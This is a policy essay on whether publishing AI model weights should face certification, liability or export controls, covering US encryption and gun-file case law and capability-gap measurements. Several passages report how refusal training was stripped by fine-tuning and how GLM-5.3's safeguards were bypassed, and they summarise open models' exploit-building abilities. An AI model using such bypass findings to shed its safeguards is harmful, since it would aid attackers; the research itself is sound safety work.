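# Treating released AI model weights as a hazardous capability: certification, liability and export controls

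## What changes when model weights are published

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them (Forkast, 2026). Weights are stored as computer files, so anyone who has them can copy and alter them, and can run the model if they also have its architecture, the design that fixes how the weights combine. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. Policymakers have therefore argued over whether to treat publishing weights like transferring a dangerous technology, which may require a certificate or licence and may bring liability for harm, or like publishing software, which the law mostly does not restrict.

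The best-known commercial models, such as Claude and GPT, are hosted, meaning that the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source". *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), reserved "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few prominent releases go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

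### What the developer loses and what users gain

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models: broader access, more room for customization, the ability to run the model on one's own hardware, the developer's inability to withdraw access, and the developer's inability to monitor use. A developer can ask download sites to remove a file, but existing copies keep working and users can share them directly. Limits on who may download a model are also weak. Meta's limits on its first LLaMA model failed in March 2023.

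The provider of a hosted model can see incoming requests, block some of them, ban users, and repair a safeguard the day after someone finds a way round it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are released. The developer can still publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Some monitoring is still possible where a cloud company runs the open model for its customers because, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, a dedicated host knows which models it is running. This monitoring does not cover copies on private machines.

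Most of these losses benefit users. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, a company can build on one knowing that the provider cannot change or retire it, and safety researchers can study its internals. Mozilla gives examples from places that commercial providers serve poorly: speech models for te reo Māori, and a crop-disease tool that East African farmers run on a phone with no signal. Kapoor and colleagues claimed wider benefits for innovation, science, transparency and competition, and for spreading the power to decide what a model may do, but they qualified several of these claims. For instance, weights alone do not let a researcher trace a bias back to the training data, and open developers rarely get the user feedback that hosted providers use to improve their products. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) predicts that open weights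 will help firms that build applications, but describes the effect on competition among firms that train the models as uncertain.

Developers of open-weight models argue for release in similar terms, and this argument contributed to a public campaign for open weights in 2026. Some also accept that the risks are real. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls safe open-weight models public goods, concedes that release is irreversible, and favours releasing models in stages.

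### Two approaches and three instruments

The hazardous-capability approach regulates weights by the harm they make possible, while the published-code approach treats them as published information, free to share unless a narrow exception applies. A constitutional argument for the published-code approach in the United States is that weights are a form of speech.

Supporters of regulation have three main instruments, which apply at different times. Certification comes before release, when a regulator or an approved private body finds that a developer or a model meets a set standard. A certification law must say which models it covers, often by setting a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which the rule applies. Export control applies at the moment of transfer. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software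 and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the rules and decides who needs a licence. Liability comes after harm, when an injured person sues the developer for damages, although the prospect of paying may change what the developer does beforehand.

Publishing model weights makes certification, export controls and liability harder to apply. A certifier can stop a bad release only before it happens, because it can't be reversed. Export controls work on an exporter and a known recipient, but a public download page has no known recipient. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The developer can still be held liable after publication,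 but the person who did the harm may be a stranger who altered the model first.

How much this matters depends on what a released model lets people do that they could not do before. Timing is part of the answer, because new capabilities usually appear in hosted models first.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its internal tests through most of 2025. The estimate combines two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. The second kind simulates attacks on company networks, in which a model must carry out a long chain of steps on its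 own. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has few of them and they lack the active defenders that a well-run company would have.

Price matters as well as delay. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with the Claude models that AISI used for comparison and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, but that model did not get as far.

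Later measurements are similar. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a combined cyber score from the research group Epoch AI and placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind closed models. The gap in general ability looks shorter. Epoch AI put it at four months on average for the period from January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date when a public proprietary model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days only because time had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

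These figures come from different tests, so they cannot be combined into a trend line. They also measure the gap only from public releases, and as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. I would still be surprised if a measure put the gap at several years.

None of them puts it at as much as a year.

### Whether safeguards survive release

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train that refusal away. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions OpenAI studied before it released these open-weight models in August 2025. The first was whether an adversary could train the larger model further until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cyber. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do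 in biology. "High" is a threshold in OpenAI's own risk framework, and in biology it means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained an open-weight model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. Further training cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general ability intact. They then tried to raise its skill in two fields, giving it a web browser and expert material for biology and 264 security puzzles for cybersecurity.

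In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold, on one of four in-house tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight rival. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test, and no model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold, and the company released it.

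Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so their comparison is cautious and probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. Their estimate of the model's maximum capability is less certain because their training sets were small and their tools simple. An attacker with better ones might have got more out of gpt-oss.

A safeguard might last longer if the model never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model was trained on all the data. For the others, a filter flagged documents using keywords associated with dual-use biology. In some versions, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. Filtering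 took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training.

The team then tested whether its models could relearn the filtered material by training them for up to 10,000 more steps on some 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. In earlier studies, safeguards of that kind had been undone within several hundred steps. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

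Despite filtering, the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, as a search tool would. A second kind of safeguard reduced that problem, but nothing the team tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents. The tests also used small models, with about 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3, and measured harmless stand-in knowledge, mostly through multiple-choice questions.

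For gpt-oss, by contrast, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, and in the company's study Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Reducing the amount of text on a subject may have little effect even when removing it all has a large one. Filtering looks less promising for cyber, because most of gpt-oss's failures there came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which developers are working to fix for commercial reasons.

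### Marginal risk and the choice to monitor

A dangerous capability in a released model is not yet an argument for restricting the release, since the same help may be available elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues built their 2024 analysis on this point. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes their method in six steps:

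1. Specify the threat: who would misuse the model, and how.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights adds.
5. Assess how hard it is to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, bioweapons and cyberattacks, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They argued that much of the disagreement about open models arose because researchers were addressing different steps in assessing that risk. The missing evidence did not establish that the risk was low for every kind of misuse, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences did.

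The US government took a similar position. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report considered restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, or accepting and promoting openness. NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended monitoring, which meant collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. The government would impose no restrictions for the time being but would keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later. The agency wrote that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as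 quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

Critics of marginal risk object to the baseline. If each new open-weight model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release adds little risk compared with its predecessor, but the tenth carries the sum of all ten additions compared with the world before AI. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario and calls for a fixed level of tolerable risk alongside the marginal comparison. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes a similar problem among competitors, where a single company that lowers its precautions can lead many others to lower theirs. Wallace and colleagues, whose study relied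 largely on marginal comparisons, warned that a series of open releases could reach high or critical capability without any single release standing out.

Defenders of the marginal view reasonably answer that blocking one file achieves little when an equally capable file is already on thousands of computers. A regulator can use the recent baseline to work out what stopping this release would achieve, and the older one to judge whether the whole series has gone too far.

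### What the models of 2026 change

Open-weight models improved quickly in the summer of 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran shortly before the model's weights were released. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, up from GLM-5.2's 24 percent. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome on the benchmark, which the best closed models achieved on about half the flaws. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

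GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete, working exploits on its own. In April, the researchers' employer, Anthropic, had described Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this and had restricted access to trusted defenders. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time and never got past those of the Claude models. Anthropic sells hosted models and has an interest in that comparison, though CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

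An experiment by Epoch AI shows how the marginal-risk steps apply to such a model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each, working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. The threat is a criminal who attacks before people update. Skilled attackers could already do this, and the existing defence is to ship updates faster. The model makes such attacks cheaper and reduces the skill they require. The main uncertainty is how often an exploit leads to harm. Lambert, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), points out that the attacker still has to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

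Lambert had argued that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights would have left the world "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk. At the time, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible damage. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, called "Black October". At the end of that month Lambert nervously kept to most of the argument, but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, because it understated the trouble to readers who did not already expect a hard period. The disclosures are hard to read as evidence either way, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic in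 the same article, replied that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

The 2026 results strengthen the objection about accumulation, at least in cyber. Within months, a run of open releases gave anyone who could afford the hardware a capability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general access. The results also give the marginal method more to measure, since the clearest difference between GLM-5.3 and the closed models of the spring is in its safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would tie precautions to a release's distance from the closed frontier, with outside audits for models that exceed it and lighter measures for those well below. Because the frontier moves, a model that needed an audit in April could qualify for the lighter measures a year later with its dangerous abilities unchanged, which would be safe only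 if defences had improved in the meantime.

NTIA left room for restrictions but did not specify at what point they should begin. Two years later, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still found no clear mechanism for moving from monitoring to restriction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should release an advanced model's weights.

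## Encryption source code and the free-speech argument

The published-code approach comes from a dispute over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s the United States controlled strong encryption software as a weapon. Programmers argued that source code, the human-readable text of a program, was speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that nobody should need a licence to publish it. Opponents of restrictions on model weights now rely on their slogan, "code is speech", although the courts decided less than it suggests.

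### Encryption as a munition

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President put goods and software on the United States Munitions List, and exporting a listed item requires a licence from the State Department. Besides tanks and missiles, the list included software that could keep information secret.

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal authorities opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's complete source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not stop its export. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version from exported paper copies and rebuilt the working program.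 This method is impractical for a large model's weights, since Kimi K3's would fill 2.8 billion pages at a thousand numbers per page.

Phil Karn, an engineer, sued over the different treatment of source code on paper and on disk. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's textbook, which prints the source code of several ciphers, needed an export licence. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a defense article.

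### What the courts held

Karn lost in March 1996. A federal trial judge in Washington assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code on the disk. The judge found the export control content-neutral, meaning that it did not depend on the ideas in the code. The government's concern was that a machine-readable file would make it easier for foreigners to encrypt their messages. A content-neutral law that burdens speech must pass intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden speech no more than that interest requires. The judge held that the export control met this test.

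While Karn's appeal was pending, President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the EAR. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules, without ruling on the free-speech claim. *Karn* therefore left only a trial court's opinion, which binds no other court. The new rules kept the distinction that Karn had exposed. Anyone could export encryption source code printed in a book, but the same code in electronic form needed a licence, even to be posted on a website that foreigners could visit.

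Daniel Bernstein's legal challenge was more successful, for a time. As a graduate student in mathematics, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. A federal trial court in California ruled for Bernstein under the old rules in 1996 and under the new ones in 1997. It treated the licensing system as a prior restraint, a restriction that prevents expression instead of punishing it afterwards.

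A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a ruling on gun files, gives the most careful recent account of the panel's reasoning. The Ninth Circuit majority found that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and to let colleagues check their work. It limited its conclusion to encryption source code as people in that field used it, and expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. The majority faulted the licensing system because officials had almost unlimited discretion, an application referred to the President had no deadline, and the courts could not review a refusal. The dissenting judge called encryption source code a tool for building encryption machines, even if academics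 also used it for other purposes.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein* is no longer binding precedent. In September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then changed its export rules, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still cite the opinion for its reasoning.

The opinion in *Junger v. Daley*, by contrast, survived. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website to show students how computers work. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court also said that judges should consider what the code does when deciding whether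 a regulation is justified, and it chose intermediate scrutiny as the test. It sent the case back to the district court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

A third appeals court, the Second Circuit, applied that test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld a federal ban on distributing a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer sends them to another, but it allowed the ban because the restriction applied to the code's ability to instruct a computer to decrypt a disc.

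No appeals court decision now in force holds that the encryption controls were unconstitutional. Under *Junger* and *Corley*, a government that restricts source code may have to justify the restriction in court, as it did successfully in *Corley*.

### How published code left the export rules

Programmers gained more from regulations than from court rulings. The EAR has a general exclusion for published material, in 15 C.F.R. § 734.7. Unclassified software or technology counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website, putting it in a public library or handing it out at a conference open to anyone interested is enough. The EAR then no longer applies to it, even if it would be useful to a foreign military.

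Encryption was an exception to this exclusion, and the Commerce Department narrowed the exception in four steps:

1. In January 2000 it allowed people to publish free encryption source code without a licence or prior review. They had to email the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country.
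2. In January 2011 it took published object code out of the EAR if the matching source code was also public and met the conditions.
3. In September 2016 it took the published source code out too, once the publisher had sent the notice.
4. In March 2021 it dropped the notice for most code. The requirement remains for "non-standard cryptography", which means secret or proprietary methods that no recognized standards body has approved.

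Over two decades, publishers of encryption source code went from needing the government's permission to only having to notify it, and most no longer have to do even that. No court ordered these changes. An agency wrote the exclusion and its exceptions, and an agency could add an exception for weights, subject to its governing statutes and whatever the First Amendment requires. When BIS first controlled the weights of advanced closed models in January 2025, it did not extend the control to published weights.

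The exclusion also applies only to weights that are openly available. A developer that gives weights only to approved applicants, as Meta did with its first LLaMA model, has a weaker claim to have published them than one that lets anyone download them. A cautious, staged release may therefore face more export regulation than an unrestricted one.

### Gun files as the counter-case

BIS has already made an exception for one kind of dangerous file, those used to print guns. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days, after about 100,000 downloads, the State Department cited the munitions rules and told the company to take the files down. The company complied, then sued in 2015. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the rules while the case continued. The majority thought the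 possible harm to national security outweighed the company's interest and did not decide whether the files were speech. The dissenting judge thought the restriction was an unlawful prior restraint.

The federal government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts how the dispute continued. Several states won court orders against the change in federal policy, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents without a gun manufacturer's licence.

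In 2020 the government moved many civilian firearms from the Munitions List to the EAR. The published exclusion would then have freed the gun files as soon as someone posted them, so BIS added § 734.7(c). Under that paragraph, a file stays subject to the EAR, even after publication, if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, that the EAR controls;
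- someone makes it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format;
- it is ready for insertion into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that will make the part.

Anyone who wants to post such a file needs permission from BIS first. The requirement does not cover a book about gunsmithing or a drawing that someone would have to convert before a machine could use it. States challenged the new arrangement as too weak, and a trial judge blocked it. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit reversed that order because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision. The court did not rule on whether paragraph (c) violates the First Amendment.

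The case against New Jersey's law produced the most important recent ruling on code. Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is protected expression. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit unanimously disagreed. It held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside it. A person who wants protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Five matters bear on that:

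- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- what purpose it serves;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The court rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music. It reasoned that playing a score is always expressive, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. If all code were protected speech, laws against distributing ransomware would be suspect. The court also rejected the argument that the files were protected as "information" and compared them to navigational charts. Courts have treated those charts as products even though they convey facts.

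The appeals court then dismissed the case on narrower grounds. The company's complaint listed file types, including plain-text notes about gun laws, without explaining which ones New Jersey had banned or what the banned ones communicated. The trial court had invited the company to add those facts, but the company declined. The appeals court therefore did not decide whether a printable gun file is speech.

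People have read the result in opposite ways. Everytown, a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in the case, called its commentary *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. Bloomberg Law's reading is fair up to a point, since the Third Circuit had not previously held that code could be covered. Everytown's title overstates a ruling about a thin complaint. The practical effect is that publishers of source code in the Third Circuit must prove that it qualifies for protection, whereas the Sixth Circuit presumes that it does.

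The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", and argued that the appeals courts are now openly divided.

### Whether weights are expression

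The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or model weights are speech. Commenters raised the question in 2024, when the federal government asked for views on open models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of the report that recommended monitoring, recorded an argument that the First Amendment protects sharing weights, just as some courts have held that it protects open-source software. The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) warned that the government might have to tailor its policies to satisfy the First Amendment.

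The case against First Amendment protection for weights starts with how they are produced. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about California's bill SB 1047, points out that people do not write weights and cannot read them. Leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power to begin to understand what happens inside a medium-sized model. The Supreme Court usually treats conduct as expression when someone intends a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it, and a list of numbers from a training run seems to fail both tests. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, also distinguishes weights, which mainly instruct machines, from source code, which people use to express ideas to each other.

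In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the lawsuits that AI regulation could provoke, Mark and Scher (2025) thought that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with colleagues. They argued that weights are closer to object code, "which the Ninth Circuit declined to grant First Amendment protection in *Bernstein*". This overstates the precedent, because the Ninth Circuit left object code undecided for lack of evidence and later withdrew the whole opinion. *Corley*, which is still good law, accepted that object code can be speech between programmers. Weights may still be closer to object code, but that does not settle whether the First Amendment protects them.

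A developer could reply that people do communicate with weights. Researchers who train several versions of a model to compare them, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did with filtered biology data, can publish the weights so that others can test their findings, since nobody can run a model from a paper's description of it. Bernstein made much the same argument about Snuffle, and it fits the Third Circuit's test, which depends on who uses the code and for what. But this argument protects a particular use of the weights rather than the weights themselves, so a company that releases them for customers to build products on would have a harder time showing that it was taking part in a scientific exchange.

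Another argument for protection starts from a model's outputs. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases protection for AI outputs on the public's right to receive information and on editorial control, a publisher's right to choose what to carry. An essay in Lawfare describes language models as models of "pure speech" and concludes that rules aimed at them should face the most demanding test. If outputs are protected, banning the weights that produce them resembles banning a printing press. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers, even though these materials are not themselves expressive.

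Salib, a law professor, has answered most of these points by arguing that a model's output is neither its maker's speech nor its user's, because neither of them intends or even knows what it will be. On this view, models are tools that help people speak, and rules about such tools face a less strict test. The editorial-control argument is also weaker for open-weight models. A company that hosts its model can say that the model's refusals and manner reflect the company's own choices. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to undo those choices, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did with an OpenAI model, and the altered model's output is hard to attribute to the original developer. This objection has less force against the argument from the listener's right to receive information, because that right does not depend on the developer's control.

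Weights are probably a functional part that some people sometimes use expressively. The First Amendment would then cover them only in some cases, and a developer planning a lawsuit would choose its facts accordingly. In June 2026, after the government's order to Anthropic over two Claude models, the policy writer Dean Ball asked what facts would best show that making, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quoted Ball's warning that lawyers had to move beyond "'code is speech' copium". A researcher trying to publish a model that accompanies a paper would be a stronger plaintiff than a company trying to publish a product.

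### Which test a release rule would face

Suppose Congress required a regulator's approval before anyone could publish the weights of a highly capable model. The First Amendment would not apply to the rule if weights are purely functional. If it does cover weights, the outcome would depend on how a court classifies the restriction.

A flat government order against publication is the hardest kind of prior restraint to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Justice Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher doubted that predictions about future AI could meet this standard. They classified approval rules as administrative prior restraints, under which an official applies published criteria and may permit publication.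 Courts allow such schemes more often but still view them with suspicion.

Courts would also ask whether the rule depends on content. A law that singles out particular subjects or messages must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test called strict scrutiny that few laws survive. Mark and Scher argued that safety tests examine dangerous conduct, not opinions, and contrasted them with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. But they conceded that a court could disagree. Testers judge a language model by reading what it writes, and instructions for a biological weapon are text on a particular subject. Safety training can also change how a model behaves on matters unrelated to safety, including politics. The Supreme Court gave regulators some help in 2022, when it held that a billboard rule was not content-based merely because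 an official had to read the sign to apply it.

If strict scrutiny applies, the government would find it easier to show a compelling interest than to show that its restrictions are narrowly tailored. On the government's interest, Mark and Scher relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. They suggested that AI help with biological weapons would fit this precedent better than loss of control over AI, which a court might find too abstract. However, the ban in *Holder* covered support given to, or coordinated with, a known terrorist group, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently. This limit matters for open weights because a developer that posts them publicly is not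 coordinating with anyone.

It would be harder for the government to show that a restriction on releasing weights is narrowly tailored. An American rule cannot recall weights that a Chinese developer has already published, so a court could reasonably ask what the government gains by blocking a weaker American model. Evidence of marginal risk would therefore matter in court as well as in policymaking. A rule that exempted models no more dangerous than those already public would be easier to defend, but it would not address risk that accumulates from release to release.

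Intermediate scrutiny is easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny. Lawfare's essay on SB 1047 predicted that laws restricting weights would survive it because they target what weights enable, not what they express. Courts have taken this view of source code, which is far more expressive than weights. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and upheld the law with considerable deference to the government's judgment about national security. Under *Junger*, the government must still show that the harms are real and that the regulation would reduce them directly. The cyber results of 2026 would help a regulator show this for models that build working exploits, but they would do little to support a rule that covered every model above a compute threshold, regardless of its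 capabilities.

### Building an approval process that could survive

Courts consider a licensing scheme's procedure as well as its purpose. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court held that a censorship board could operate only if the censor had to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected, any restraint before a court ruling was brief and had a fixed limit, and a final court decision came promptly. Later cases also required clear standards for the licensing official and relaxed the duty to go to court for some ordinary business licences.

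Mark and Scher wrote that a content-neutral scheme would not need these safeguards, which is only partly right. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court excused a content-neutral permit system for parks from the *Freedman* procedure, but still required adequate standards and effective review by a court. Mark and Scher themselves advised lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, similarly concluded that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system that licenses them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is a sensible precaution for a legislator. Good procedures would be some burden even if weights turn out to be unprotected, but a licensing law without them could fail entirely if a court decides that weights are speech.

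Applied to model weights, the safeguards raise practical problems that a film board did not have:

To refuse a release, a regulator would need to name the capabilities that justify refusal, such as meaningful help to a novice making a known pathogen, and the tests that measure them. It could not refuse merely because the release "might harm national security". Developers and researchers have not agreed on a standard that specifies these capabilities and tests.

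Testing takes time, and models age quickly. A 90-day review would have more than doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at release. The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses its review deadline. Automatic approval protects the developer, but it would let a slow regulator cause an irreversible release.

A judge must be able to quickly review a refusal to allow a model's release. That will be difficult if the refusal rests on classified intelligence about who might misuse the model, or on test results that would help an attacker.

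*Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas most certification schemes put it on the developer. Mark and Scher's proposal combines the two, since developers must make a case that their model is safe, yet the government must justify a denial. A law could reconcile these demands by requiring the developer to submit test results and the regulator to prove from them that the model crosses a stated threshold. If the tests were inconclusive, the regulator could not block the release, whereas under an aviation-style scheme it could refuse the certificate.

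## Bird-flu papers, a hydrogen-bomb article and hacking tools

Governments have also tried to restrict technical information other than encryption, and people who want to control model weights cite such attempts as precedents. The closest precedents involve two papers on bird flu in 2011 and 2012, a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, and hacking tools that about forty countries agreed to put under export control in 2013.

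### The bird-flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made an H5N1 bird-flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu behaves in ferrets much as it does in people. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

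The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the review took five and a half weeks, hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On November 21 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone remake the viruses. It could not order this, and US law at the time did not stop scientists from posting such work online.

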